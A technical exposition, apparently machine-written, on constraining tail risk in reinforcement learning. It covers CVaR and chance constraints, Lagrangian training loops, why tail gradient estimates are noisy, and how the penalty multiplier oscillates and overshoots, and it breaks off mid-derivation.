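# Gradient variance and Lagrangian instability when constraining tail risk

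## Constraints on rare harms and the Lagrangian training loop

A tail-risk constraint limits how bad the worst outcomes of a decision-making system may be, rather than limiting its average outcome. Much of the vocabulary comes from finance, where a fund may want to cap its exposure to a rare collapse, but such constraints also matter in robotics and any other field where one failure can outweigh many successes. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error, developers commonly enforce the limit with a Lagrange multiplier, an adjustable weight on violations that rises while the system exceeds the limit and falls when the system is safely within it. Few trial runs land in the tail, so the estimates that guide learning vary a great deal from one batch of runs to the next. The multiplier's updates depend on the same estimates,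 so it can oscillate, overshoot its proper value or stay too high for a long time.

### Policies, costs and constrained decision processes

The standard model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. At each step t, the learning system, or agent, observes a state sₜ and takes an action aₜ. It then receives a reward rₜ and moves to a random next state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A policy π(a | s; θ) gives the probability of each action in each state. Training adjusts the parameters θ, which are typically the weights of a neural network. One complete run of the policy is a trajectory τ with total reward R(τ). Ordinary reinforcement learning seeks the θ that maximizes the average total reward, J(θ) = E[R(τ)].

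A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost cₜ at each step and a limit on some statistic of the total. The total cost over one run is the cost return:

C(τ) = c₀ + c₁ + c₂ + …

Many papers discount later costs, which changes the values but not the structure of the problem. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, keep reward and cost separate because reward measures task performance and cost measures safety. This separation is optional, and Zeng and Dixit (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, train a four-legged robot with no cost signal. They constrain the low end of the reward instead, so a bad run is one that earns little reward.

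Subtracting a penalty from the reward and training as usual is simpler than enforcing an explicit limit, but the size of the penalty is hard to choose. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with a self-driving car rewarded for arriving quickly. The best policy under that reward may drive very close to other cars and to pedestrians, so the designer adds a bonus for staying in safe states. But no simple relation connects the size of the bonus to the probability of staying safe, and the right size also depends on the reward. If the bonus is too large, the car stays safe by never reaching its destination. The paper also shows that, for a relaxed form of its safety problem and a rich enough class of policies, weights and explicit limits give the same set of trade-offs. The case for an explicit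 limit is therefore practical, because a designer can usually state an acceptable risk far more easily than the weight that would produce it, and can leave the weight to the algorithm.

### Three limits on one cost distribution

Let d be the cost limit and ε the tail fraction, a small number such as 0.01. An expected-cost constraint requires the average cost return over all runs to stay within d:

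E[C(τ)] ≤ d

A chance constraint allows the cost return to exceed d, but only with probability ε or less:

P(C(τ) > d) ≤ ε

The third type limits the conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, which is the average cost return over the worst ε of runs:

CVaR(C) ≤ d

Suppose a policy has a cost of 0 in 99 runs out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the remaining one. Its average cost is 1, but its CVaR at ε = 0.01 is 100, because the worst 1% of runs contains only the run with a cost of 100. The table uses d = 10 and ε = 0.01, and adds a second policy whose rare failure has ten times the cost.

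| Constraint | One run in 100 costs 100 | One run in 100 costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost at most 10 | 1: satisfied | 10: satisfied |
| Probability of exceeding 10 at most 0.01 | 0.01: satisfied | 0.01: satisfied |
| CVaR at most 10 | 100: violated | 1,000: violated |

The tail fraction matters as much as the limit. At ε = 0.05, the tail is the worst five runs in every 100, which are one costly run and four with zero cost, so the first policy's CVaR drops to 20. At ε = 1, the tail contains every run and CVaR equals the mean. At ε = 0.005, the tail is only half as large as the group of costly runs. *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization* (Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev, 2008) gives the general definition for such cases, which counts only the fraction of an outcome that fits in the tail. CVaR is still 100, and the chance constraint now fails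 too, because 0.01 exceeds 0.005.

Chance constraints are also called value-at-risk (VaR) constraints. VaR is the smallest threshold that at most a fraction ε of runs exceed, so requiring VaR ≤ d is the same as requiring P(C(τ) > d) ≤ ε. Both policies in the table have a VaR of 0 at ε = 0.01. Finance papers usually index VaR and CVaR by the confidence level 1 − ε, so "99% CVaR" means CVaR at ε = 0.01.

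A policy that satisfies the CVaR constraint always satisfies the chance constraint with the same d and ε. Suppose that more than a fraction ε of the runs have costs above d. Then every run in the worst ε has a cost above d, so their average is also above d and the CVaR constraint is violated. A policy can, however, satisfy the chance constraint and violate the CVaR constraint, as the table shows, because the chance constraint limits how many runs exceed d but not by how much. Tangri and Calliess therefore treat CVaR as a "safe approximation" of the chance constraint that admits a smaller set of policies.

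Whether the extra strictness is worthwhile depends on the harm. A chance constraint suits a clear-cut failure, such as a robot hitting an obstacle, where the main concern is how often it happens. When severity varies, ignoring it can lead to policies with rare but enormous losses. Sarykalin and colleagues compare a trader, who may prefer VaR, the looser measure, because he does not pay for a catastrophic loss himself, with the owner of the company, who does. They also see some merit in VaR's insensitivity to extreme losses when data on those losses are poor, since CVaR is only as good as the tail model it uses.

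### CVaR as a minimisation

Computing CVaR from its definition means first finding the threshold that marks off the worst ε of runs and then averaging beyond it. That threshold moves whenever the policy changes. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, found a formula that does both jobs at once:

CVaR(C) = min over η of { η + E[(C − η)⁺] / ε }

Here (x)⁺ means x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, and η is a trial threshold between ordinary runs and tail runs. Raising η by one unit adds 1 to the first term, but it also removes one unit of excess from every run above the threshold, which lowers the second term by P(C > η)/ε. Raising η therefore lowers the total as long as more than a fraction ε of the runs lie above it, so the minimum is where that share has fallen to ε, which is the VaR. At that η, the formula equals the average of C beyond the threshold.

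For the policy with a rare cost of 100 and ε = 0.05, the expression equals 20 + 0.8η for any η between 0 and 100. Its minimum, at η = 0, is the CVaR of 20. At ε = 0.01, the expression equals 100 for every η in that range, so all of these values minimize it. Rockafellar and Uryasev prove, for continuous losses, that the best values of η can form an interval in this way, with the VaR at its left end.

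The formula turns a statement about a quantile into an ordinary average plus one extra number to adjust, and samples can estimate an average directly. With N trajectories τ₁, …, τ_N the estimate is

η + (1/(εN)) Σᵢ (C(τᵢ) − η)⁺

Runs that cost less than η add nothing to the sum.

### The policy gradient and the score

To improve a policy, an algorithm needs the policy gradient, the direction in the space of parameters θ that raises an average such as J(θ) fastest. The difficulty is that θ affects J only through the probabilities of the trajectories. Since the gradient of a probability P equals P times the gradient of log P,

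∇J(θ) = Σ_τ ∇P(τ) R(τ) = E[ g(τ) R(τ) ], where g(τ) = ∇ log P(τ)

The vector g(τ) is the score of the trajectory. The probability of a trajectory is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the transition terms drop out because they do not contain θ. What remains is the gradient of the log-probability of the actions taken:

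g(τ) = Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ)

The agent can compute this without any knowledge of how its environment works. It runs the policy N times and averages g(τᵢ)R(τᵢ), which gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient.

In a one-step example, a policy chooses "fast" with probability p and earns F, or otherwise chooses "slow" and earns S. The average reward is pF + (1 − p)S, so its gradient in p is F − S. The score is 1/p for a fast run and −1/(1 − p) for a slow run. Multiplying each score by its reward and probability, then summing, gives the same gradient.

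The derivation doesn't require R to be a reward, so if we replace R with (C(τ) − η)⁺, the same average of scores estimates how the tail cost changes with the policy.

### The training loop

Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, put these parts together into an algorithm for CVaR constraints. They minimise one cost subject to a limit on another; with a reward to maximise, their Lagrangian becomes

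L(θ, η, λ) = −J(θ) + λ { η + E[(C(τ) − η)⁺]/ε − d }

When η has its best value, the expression in braces is the violation, the amount by which CVaR exceeds its limit. The nonnegative multiplier λ sets the penalty per unit of violation. The algorithm lowers L in θ and η and raises it in λ, looking for a saddle point, where no small change in θ or η lowers L and no small change in λ raises it. Such a point gives a locally optimal policy for the constrained problem.

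Each iteration runs as follows, with a₁, a₂ and a₃ as step sizes.

1. Sample a batch. Run the current policy N times and record R(τᵢ), C(τᵢ) and the score g(τᵢ) of each run.

2. Update η. Let n be the number of runs whose cost return is at least η:

   η ← η − a₁ λ (1 − n/(εN))

   The threshold rises if more than ε of the batch reaches it and falls if fewer do.

3. Update the policy:

   θ ← θ + a₂ { (1/N) Σᵢ g(τᵢ) R(τᵢ) − (λ/(εN)) Σᵢ g(τᵢ) (C(τᵢ) − η)⁺ }

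   The first sum makes rewarding runs more likely. The second makes runs beyond η less likely, in proportion to their excess.

4. Update the multiplier:

   λ ← λ + a₃ { η + (1/(εN)) Σᵢ (C(τᵢ) − η)⁺ − d }, kept between 0 and a ceiling

Step 4 is dual ascent, the standard update rule for a Lagrange multiplier. It raises λ in proportion to the current violation and lowers it in proportion to the slack. Because each change adds to the previous value, λ is in effect a running sum of past violations, which control engineers call integral control. Chow and colleagues compute all three updates from the same batch, using the values of θ, η and λ from the start of the iteration. If λ settles at its ceiling, they double the ceiling and restart the loop. They also shrink the step sizes at different rates, so that η moves fastest, the policy more slowly and λ slowest. Their convergence proof depends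 on this ordering.

The loop is shorter for a chance constraint because the threshold is the fixed limit d, so there is no η to learn. The policy update replaces the excess with an indicator that is 1 if a run reaches d and 0 otherwise, and it no longer divides by ε. The multiplier then changes by a₃(p − ε), where p is the share of runs in the batch that reach d.

One iteration of the earlier example shows how much a single run can affect the updates. With N = 100, ε = 0.01, d = 10 and η = 20, εN = 1. If exactly one run in the batch has a cost of 100, then n = 1 as well, so η doesn't change. The excess is 80, the estimated CVaR is 20 + 80 = 100, and λ rises by 90a₃. In the policy update, all 100 runs contribute to the reward sum, but the cost sum has only one nonzero term, the costly run's score multiplied by 80λ.

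The training loop therefore uses the tail estimate twice. The excesses beyond η determine which behaviour the policy gradient discourages and how strongly, and they also determine, through the multiplier update, how much weight the penalty carries in later iterations. Both updates divide their sums by εN, the expected number of tail runs in the batch, so both become noisier as ε shrinks, and an unlucky batch disturbs the policy and its penalty weight at the same time.

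Later algorithms keep this structure but change how the updates use the estimates. Zeng and Dixit also update η, θ and λ in that order, but they consider the plain policy step fragile and replace it with a clipped one, which caps how far an extreme run can push the policy. The η and λ updates still follow the original gradients. One variant in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) updates the policy first, with λ and the CVaR threshold held fixed, then updates those two using new runs under the new policy. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) uses different tail estimates for the policy and the multiplier. The policy update relies on a critic, a learned model that predicts the distribution of future cost. The multiplier update uses the CVaR of costs incurred over a sliding window of recent runs, so that errors in the critic do not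 feed into the multiplier.

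## Mathematical analysis of sampling: why tail gradients are noisy

In the training loop, the cost part of the policy update is λ times an estimate of the gradient of CVaR. With N sampled runs and a threshold η, that estimate is

ĝ = (1/(εN)) Σᵢ g(τᵢ) (C(τᵢ) − η)⁺

Most terms of this sum are zero, and the division by ε magnifies the few that remain.

### Which runs count

Only runs whose cost exceeds η contribute to the sum. If η is the VaR and costs vary continuously, each run exceeds η with probability ε, so about εN runs in the batch contribute. With N = 500 and ε = 0.02, that is about ten runs.

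The factor 1/ε compensates for the missing runs. Let m be the average of g(τ)(C(τ) − η) among tail runs, and let S be the average squared length of the same vector. A single run contributes m/ε on average if it lands in the tail, which happens with probability ε, and otherwise contributes 0. Its expected contribution is therefore ε · m/ε = m, which is the true gradient. The average squared length of its contribution is ε · S/ε² = S/ε. Averaging N independent runs gives

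Var(ĝ) = (S/ε − ‖m‖²)/N

The ε cancels in the mean but not in the variance. If m and S stay about the same, making ε ten times smaller leaves the size of the gradient unchanged but makes the variance about ten times larger.

This calculation holds η fixed, although the VaR changes with the policy. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014) proved in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling* that the formula is still correct when costs are continuous and bounded. A small policy change moves some runs into or out of the tail, but runs near its edge have almost no excess, so they have no first-order effect.

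The result depends on subtracting exactly η. In an ordinary policy gradient, subtracting any constant from the reward leaves the average gradient unchanged because scores average to zero over all runs, but they do not average to zero over the tail alone. Suppose a policy fails with probability 0.05, failed runs have costs uniformly distributed between 100 and 101, and other runs have zero cost. At ε = 0.01, the tail is the worst fifth of the failures, so η = 100.8 and CVaR = 100.9. If the policy's parameter is the failure probability, the score of a failed run is 1/0.05 = 20. The average excess over η in the tail is 0.1, so the gradient is 20 × 0.1 = 2. Multiplying the scores by the full costs instead gives 20 × 100.9 = 2,018, which is about a thousand times too large. Tamar and colleagues show that the error from using full costs can be arbitrarily large, and a bigger batch does not remove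 it.

### Relative variance and effective sample size

A variance means little without the size of the quantity it concerns, because both may shrink together. Tangri and Calliess therefore compare estimators by their relative variance, the variance divided by the squared size of the true value. For the CVaR gradient it is

κ² = R/(εN) − 1/N, where R = S/‖m‖²

The ratio R measures how much the tail runs differ from one another. It equals 1 if they all contribute the same vector and grows if their contributions differ in size or direction. If half the tail runs of a driving policy come from braking too late and half from braking too early, their scores largely cancel, so m is small and R is large.

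Since R is never below 1, κ² is at least (1 − ε)/(εN) for every policy. The effective sample size is εN, the expected number of contributing runs. When it is 1, the noise is at least about as large as the gradient. In a network with many parameters, an estimate with high relative variance often points in a direction nearly unrelated to the true gradient.

The average excess beyond η, which the multiplier update uses, follows the same formula without the scores. If the tail is exponential, the excess has the same distribution however high the threshold is, and its mean square is twice its squared mean, so R = 2 at every ε. The table gives the resulting relative standard deviation, √(2/(εN) − 1/N), when η is known exactly.

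| Tail fraction ε | Expected tail runs in a batch of 500 | Relative standard deviation | Batch size needed for 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 | 19% | 1,900 |
| 0.05 | 25 | 28% | 3,900 |
| 0.02 | 10 | 44% | 9,900 |
| 0.01 | 5 | 63% | 19,900 |
| 0.001 | 0.5 | 200% | 199,900 |

Heavier tails increase the noise. If the chance of exceeding a cost x falls as 1/x³, then R = 4, and the figure for ε = 0.02 rises from 44% to 63%. If the chance falls as 1/x² or more slowly, the variance of the excess is infinite, and so is the relative variance at any batch size.

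The multiplier responds to the violation, CVaR − d, which may be smaller than the average excess. Suppose the average excess is 10 and CVaR is 5 above the limit. At ε = 0.02, the standard error of 44% is 4.4 units of cost, or 89% of the violation.

### Batches without a single violation

Chance constraints have the same difficulty, but more severely. If a policy exceeds d with probability p = 0.001, a batch of 500 runs contains no violation with probability 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%. The measured share of violations is then 0, so the multiplier changes by a₃(0 − ε) = −a₃ε, just as it would if the policy never exceeded d. The cost part of the policy update is also zero, so the update in that iteration depends only on reward.

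Suppose the permitted probability is ε = 0.0005, half the policy's actual rate. The multiplier should rise, and on average it does, by 0.0005a₃ per iteration. But it falls by 0.0005a₃ in 61% of batches, rises by 0.0015a₃ in the 30% that contain one violation, and rises further in the remaining 9%. Most updates therefore move the multiplier in the wrong direction, and it rises on average only because the less frequent increases are larger.

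With a CVaR constraint, if no run in the batch exceeds η, the CVaR estimate drops to η and the multiplier changes by a₃(η − d). For example, if η = 9, d = 10 and the true CVaR is 14, the policy violates its constraint by 4, but the multiplier falls as if the CVaR were 1 below the limit.

### Indicator, CVaR and mean-variance estimates

Tangri and Calliess also study a constraint that does not need to single out tail runs. It uses Cantelli's inequality, which bounds the probability of a large cost for any distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

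P(C(τ) ≥ μ + k) ≤ σ²/(σ² + k²), for any k > 0

Setting k = d − μ and requiring the right-hand side to be at most ε gives

(1/ε − 1) σ² ≤ (d − μ)²

A policy that satisfies this condition and has μ ≤ d also satisfies the chance constraint. Every run with a nonzero cost helps to estimate μ and σ². Tangri and Calliess build their Canary algorithm on this bound. In Proposition 5.5, they compare its relative variance with those of the indicator and CVaR estimates, where f is the share of runs with a nonzero cost and "order" means that the relative variance stays between two fixed multiples of the rate.

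| Estimate | Runs that contribute | Expected number | Order of relative variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator of violation | Cost above d | pN | 1/(pN) |
| CVaR | Cost above the VaR | εN | 1/(εN) |
| Mean-variance bound | Any cost | fN | 1/(fN) |

The rates apply to both the constraint's value and its gradient. A policy that meets the chance constraint must have p ≤ ε, so the indicator and CVaR estimates both get worse as ε shrinks. The share f does not depend on ε. If the cost is energy and every run uses some, then f = 1 and all 500 runs contribute to the estimate.

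The mean-variance estimate is less noisy partly because it is for a different and much stricter constraint. The bound must hold for every distribution with the same mean and variance, so it requires d to be at least √(1/ε − 1) standard deviations above the mean, which is 7 at ε = 0.02 and about 32 at ε = 0.001. For exponentially distributed costs with mean 1, the lowest limit allowed at ε = 0.02 is 3.9 under the chance constraint, 4.9 under CVaR and 8 under the mean-variance bound. At ε = 0.001, these limits are 6.9, 7.9 and 32.6.

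### The assumptions behind the rates

Proposition 5.5 assumes that the cost limit and the VaR are positive and that no cluster of runs has a cost exactly equal to the VaR. These conditions ensure that a share ε of runs lies above the threshold. At ε = 0.01, a policy with zero cost in 99 out of 100 runs has a VaR of 0, so it does not meet these conditions.

Tangri and Calliess call costs sparse when f ≤ ε. The VaR is then 0, so the runs above it are those with any cost. CVaR and the mean-variance bound use the same runs and have the same effective sample size, fN. If only collisions incur a cost and one run in 100 ends in a collision, a batch of 500 contains about five informative runs under either method. The third rate is an improvement only when costs are dense (f > ε).

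Density alone is not enough, because the proposition also assumes that R stays below some constant K however small p, ε and f become. For the mean-variance bound, this must hold for both the cost and the squared cost. Take a policy that costs 1 in 999 runs out of 1,000 and 1,000 in the remaining one. Every run has a cost, so f = 1, but the rare run accounts for 99.9% of the average squared cost. In a batch of 500, the relative standard deviation of that average is 141%, the same as if only the rare runs counted. Making the catastrophe rarer makes R larger, so no single K works for all such policies. The advantage therefore holds for costs like energy use, where most runs contribute similar amounts. It can disappear when a rare disaster is added to small everyday costs, which is the situation that often motivates a tail constraint.

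A further assumption applies only to the mean-variance bound. The estimate of this bound is a weighted sum of the average cost and the average squared cost. If the weights have opposite signs, the two terms may nearly cancel, which shrinks the signal without reducing the noise. This can happen only when the average cost exceeds εd, and the proposition assumes that the terms never come close to cancelling completely. The analysis also starts with weights that depend on the true average cost, which is unknown during training. Using the measured average instead adds a bias that shrinks as 1/N. Under one more condition on the gradients, the value keeps its rate to leading order, and the relative variance of the gradient is still at most of order 1/(fN).

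The last assumption fixes how far the policy is from its limit, relative to the part of the constraint that must be estimated from samples. Without it, the relative variance of any constraint value becomes infinite at the limit, where the true violation is zero. For the indicator, the assumption means that p stays a fixed fraction of ε, and the noise depends heavily on that fraction. With ε = 0.02 and N = 500, the standard error of the measured share is 44% of the slack when p = 0.01, but about three times the slack when p = 0.018. In the second case, a single batch can hardly show whether the policy is inside the limit.

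For CVaR, the assumption means that the slack is proportional to the average excess beyond the VaR. This can fail if costs have a maximum. As ε shrinks, the VaR approaches that maximum and the excess has little room to vary, so at a fixed slack the CVaR can become easier to estimate. The relative variance of the gradient estimate is still at least (1 − ε)/(εN), so a training run can produce a fairly accurate estimate of the constraint violation but a poor estimate of the gradient needed to reduce it.

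### Sampling from the tail directly

If too few runs land in the tail, the learner can draw more of them from there. This is a form of importance sampling, in which it draws runs from a different distribution and weights each by the ratio of its original probability to its new one. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) worked out the best case for CVaR in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*. They maximise the low end of the reward, but the algebra is the same for costs.

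In their ideal sampler, every run comes from the worst ε. Each such run is 1/ε times as likely as before, so its weight is ε, which cancels the division by ε in the gradient estimate. Their Proposition 1 states that the variance of the gradient is then at most ε times its original value:

Var(ĝ, sampling from the tail) ≤ ε · Var(ĝ, ordinary sampling)

All N runs now contribute, and the relative variance becomes (R − 1)/N. For the average excess of an exponential tail, a batch of 500 gives a relative standard deviation of 4.5% at any ε. Without this change, it would be 44% at ε = 0.02 and 200% at ε = 0.001.

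The proposition assumes a negligible error in the threshold and a way to draw only bad runs. Bad runs are rarely predictable, but the conditions that make them more likely may be known, such as the hours when driving is most dangerous. The CeSoR algorithm by Greenberg and colleagues learns to sample such conditions more often. It does not attempt exact tail sampling, because even a small error in the threshold could then make some weights unbounded. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) object in *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* that many problems offer no such control over the environment.

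Where the control exists, even an imperfect sampler can help. Tamar and colleagues trained a Tetris policy at ε = 0.01 with 200 runs per batch, so ordinary sampling produced only about two tail runs per batch. Importance sampling made training converge more than twice as fast.

### Flat tails and vanishing gradients

A CVaR gradient can also be zero while the constraint is badly violated. Suppose a policy fails in 5% of its runs and every failure has a cost of 100. At ε = 0.01, the worst 1% of runs are all failures, so the VaR and the CVaR are both 100. No run has a cost above η = 100, so every term in the gradient estimate is zero. The estimate is correct, because lowering the failure rate from 5% to 4.9% would leave the CVaR at 100.

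Greenberg and colleagues call such a flat stretch a tail barrier. They demonstrate it in a maze where the agent loses a point per step, up to 32, and earns 16 for reaching the target. The short route passes through a zone where a guard is present in 20% of runs and takes away a random number of points, 32 on average, while the long route avoids the zone. In training with the standard CVaR gradient, as many as 90% of runs reached neither the target nor the guard, so they all ended with the same return of −32. The agent took the long route in up to half the runs of a batch, but those runs never appeared among the worst 5%, and the agent did not learn to prefer that route.

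Larger batches do not solve this problem. If a share β of runs, larger than ε, has the same worst outcome, the probability of escaping within n training steps is at most

n · exp(−2N(β − ε)²)

An escape requires a batch with so few of these runs that its estimated threshold falls outside the flat stretch, which is less likely with a larger batch. With β = 0.25, ε = 0.05 and N = 400, the bound on the probability of any escape in a million steps is below 10⁻⁷. Luo and colleagues note that flat tails are especially likely when rewards take only a few distinct values, a case that proofs exclude when they assume continuous rewards.

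Both papers use CVaR as the objective, so a zero gradient stops learning. Under a constraint, the reward part of the update continues to change the policy and may by chance move it out of the region where the CVaR gradient is zero. The penalty doesn't help with this. If d = 10 in the example with failures costing 100, the violation is 90 and λ rises at every iteration, but it multiplies a zero gradient. An indicator constraint would work here, because the failure probability has a gradient and 25 of every 500 runs carry information about it. The loop of Chow and colleagues can also make progress while η is below 100, since failures then have a positive excess, but its updates move η towards 100, where the gradient vanishes.

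### Estimating the threshold from the same runs

The calculations so far assume that the true VaR is known. In practice, an algorithm often estimates it by sorting the costs in a batch and taking the one at position εN from the top, rounded up. With N = 500 and ε = 0.02, this threshold is the tenth-highest cost. The tenth run has an excess of 0, so only nine runs contribute, but the formula still divides by ten. For an exponential tail, this makes the estimated mean excess 10% too low on average. At ε = 0.01, only four of five runs contribute and the shortfall is 20%. At ε = 0.001, the threshold is the highest cost in the batch, so no run exceeds it and the gradient estimate is zero in every batch.

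Estimating the threshold η affects the CVaR value less. Because the VaR minimises Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, a small error in η has almost no effect on the result. In the exponential example at ε = 0.02, the estimated threshold varies from batch to batch by about 32% of the average excess, and the excess beyond it by about 30%. These errors are independent, so they combine to roughly 44%, the same as when η is known. Tangri and Calliess note that, in general, estimates of the value using a known or an estimated η have the same variance in large batches.

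The gradient lacks this protection. An error in η shifts the excess of every tail run by the same amount, and the scores of tail runs don't average to zero, so the error enters the gradient directly. Tamar and colleagues proved that the estimate converges to the true gradient as N grows, with a bias of order N^(−1/2) at most. *Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient* (2025), a later study of other risk measures, relies on the same bound because one of its measures needs a CVaR gradient.

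Tamar and colleagues' convergence theorem requires the bias to shrink fast enough during training, so the batch must keep growing. With a step size of 1/i at iteration i, a batch of (log i)⁴ runs is enough, or about 2,300 runs at iteration 1,000 and 36,000 at iteration one million. The theorem does not guarantee convergence for a fixed batch of 500.

### Critics, changing policies and correlated runs

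The rates in Proposition 5.5 describe plain averages over complete runs. Many algorithms instead use a critic, which can draw on earlier batches to estimate which states lead to high-cost runs, even when the current batch contains few such runs. This can reduce the variance, but it replaces some of the sampling noise with the critic's errors. The critic has to learn about rare outcomes from the same scarce data, and the proofs do not bound its error.

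The rates also apply to one fixed policy, whereas training changes the policy at every step. If the penalty works, p falls and the indicator estimate has fewer effective samples. For example, if p falls from 0.02 to 0.002, the expected number of violations in a batch of 500 falls from ten to one. Chow and colleagues carry the threshold η over from one iteration to the next, which smooths out single-batch noise, but η may then lag behind a policy that is changing quickly.

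Finally, the proofs assume that the runs in a batch are independent, although the steps within a run may depend on each other. Runs that share a starting scenario or a random disturbance break this assumption. If the contributions of every two runs to the estimate have correlation ρ, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (N − 1)ρ. With N = 500, a correlation of only 0.01 multiplies the variance by about six, so the estimate is as noisy as one from about 83 independent runs. For the exponential tail at ε = 0.02, the relative standard deviation of the average excess rises from 44% to 109%.

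## Mathematical analysis of the multiplier: oscillation, overshoot and slow recovery

Even a perfectly accurate estimate of the violation would not make the training loop stable. λ is a running sum of past violations, so it rises while the cost is above its limit and peaks when the cost returns to the limit. The penalty is by then too strong, so the cost keeps falling. λ comes down only while the policy is safer than it needs to be.

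Solving for the best λ at every iteration would not help. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the Lagrangian is linear in λ when the policy is fixed. The exact solution is therefore λ = 0 whenever the cost is below the limit and the largest allowed λ whenever it is above, so a tiny change in cost can switch the penalty from zero to its maximum. Dual ascent instead changes λ gradually, which introduces a lag.

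### The policy and the multiplier as an oscillator

Platt and Barr showed in 1988 that the lag turns the policy and the multiplier into a damped oscillator, like a weight on a spring. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, restate the derivation. Let f(θ) = −J(θ), so that training minimises f, and let v(θ) be the violation, which is negative when there is slack. For small step sizes, the updates approximate two differential equations:

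dθ/dt = −∇f − λ∇v

dλ/dt = αv

Here α is the multiplier's step size divided by the policy's, or a₃/a₂ in the training loop, and one unit of time is 1/a₂ updates. Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

d²θ/dt² + A dθ/dt + αv∇v = 0, where A = ∇²f + λ∇²v

The last term acts as a spring, pulling the policy towards the limit from either side. The matrix A, which measures how sharply the Lagrangian curves, acts as friction. Platt and Barr proved that if A is positive definite, meaning that the Lagrangian curves upwards in every direction, the system settles at a point that satisfies the constraint. They also noted that it tends to oscillate before it settles. The equations treat the limit as an exact target, so they describe an inequality constraint only while λ is above zero.

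A policy with one parameter shows the behaviour most clearly. Let f = (a/2)(θ − θ₀)² and v = bθ. Reward alone would take the policy to θ₀, and the limit is at θ = 0. The equation becomes

d²θ/dt² + a dθ/dt + αb²θ = 0

Its solutions are combinations of terms of the form e^(st), where

s² + a·s + αb² = 0

If a² is less than 4αb², the roots are complex and the policy oscillates. The damping ratio, ζ = a/(2b√α), measures how quickly the oscillations die out. At ζ = 1 (critical damping), the policy returns to the limit as fast as it can without oscillating.

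With a = 0.2, b = α = 1 and θ₀ = 5, the damping ratio is 0.1 and a full cycle lasts 6.3 units of time. At the limit, reward pushes θ upwards with strength aθ₀ = 1, so the correct value of λ is 1. Suppose training starts with λ = 0 and the policy exactly at its limit.

| Time | Violation | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| 3.2 | 0 | 1.73 |
| 4.6 | −0.63 | 1.13 |
| 6.3 | 0 | 0.47 |
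| 7.8 | 0.46 | 0.91 |

At time 3.2 the cost is back at its limit, but the multiplier has overshot its correct value by 73%. The cost therefore drops to 0.63 below the limit, the multiplier falls below its correct value, and the cost rises above the limit again. The multiplier's swings lag those of the cost by about a quarter of a cycle, as Stooke and colleagues also saw in their training curves. Each swing is 73% as large as the one before, and the violation takes about 37 units of time to settle within 0.02 of zero.

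The friction can also be zero. In the earlier one-step example, the policy chooses "fast" with probability p, and its average reward is linear in p. If only fast runs can exceed the cost limit, the probability of exceeding it is also linear in p. So with p as the parameter, a = 0 and the oscillation never dies out.

With finite steps, computing both updates from the old values of θ and λ in each iteration makes the swings grow whenever the policy's step size exceeds a/(αb²). This threshold is 0.2 in the example with friction and 0 in the one without. Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024), in *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization*, therefore update the multiplier first and use its new value in the policy update. They cite an earlier proof that this order keeps the swings bounded in the frictionless linear case. Chow and colleagues use the old values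 and rely on shrinking step sizes instead.

### The speed of the multiplier

Slowing the multiplier raises the damping ratio. In the example, the oscillation disappears once α falls to a²/(4b²) = 0.01, a hundredth of its original value. But the penalty builds up so slowly that the violation peaks at 3.7 instead of 0.86 and takes 83 units of time to settle instead of 37. At α = 0.001, the violation peaks at 4.65, close to the 5 it would reach with no constraint, and takes about 1,090 units to settle.

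Common software makes the opposite choice. Baelde (2026), in *Parametric Resonance in Primal-Dual Learning for Slowly Non-Stationary Constrained MDPs*, compared the default step sizes in three reference implementations of Lagrangian reinforcement learning. The multiplier's step size was 117 times the policy's in two of them and 167 times in the third. Baelde attributes these large multiplier step sizes to the long violations that a slow multiplier allows. With the example's a and b, a ratio of 117 would give a damping ratio of 0.009. However, nobody knows a and b for a real neural network, and Baelde treats the listed step-size ratios as upper bounds.

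A fast multiplier also amplifies disturbances. If the level of the constraint drifts up and down, as a daily spending rate might, the correct multiplier moves too, and ideally λ would follow it. In Baelde's linear model, when the drift has the same frequency as the loop's own oscillation, λ swings about αb²/a² times as widely as its correct value. That factor is 25 in the example and grows in proportion to α.

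Baelde found another instability in loops that give the policy and the multiplier different estimates of the constraint. All three implementations do this by default, using a learned critic for the policy and measured costs for the multiplier. If the environment changes periodically, the critic may lag behind the measurements, so the two estimates respond differently to the same change in policy. If the difference between their responses oscillates at twice the loop's own frequency and its size exceeds 4ζ times the average response, the loop's swings can keep growing. This threshold is 40% of the average response in the example, but under 4% at a step-size ratio of 117. Using one estimate for both updates removes this source of instability, but any bias in that estimate then shifts the limit that the loop enforces.

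### Proportional terms and quadratic penalties

Stooke and colleagues' remedy is to add friction without slowing the multiplier. Their PID Lagrangian sets λ from the current violation (P), its running sum (I) and its rate of change (D). With a proportional term of strength β but no derivative term,

λ = α∫v dt + βv

When the violation is shrinking, βv shrinks with it, so the penalty can ease off before the cost reaches the limit. In the one-parameter case, dλ/dt gains the term βb dθ/dt, and the equation becomes

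d²θ/dt² + (a + βb²) dθ/dt + αb²θ = 0

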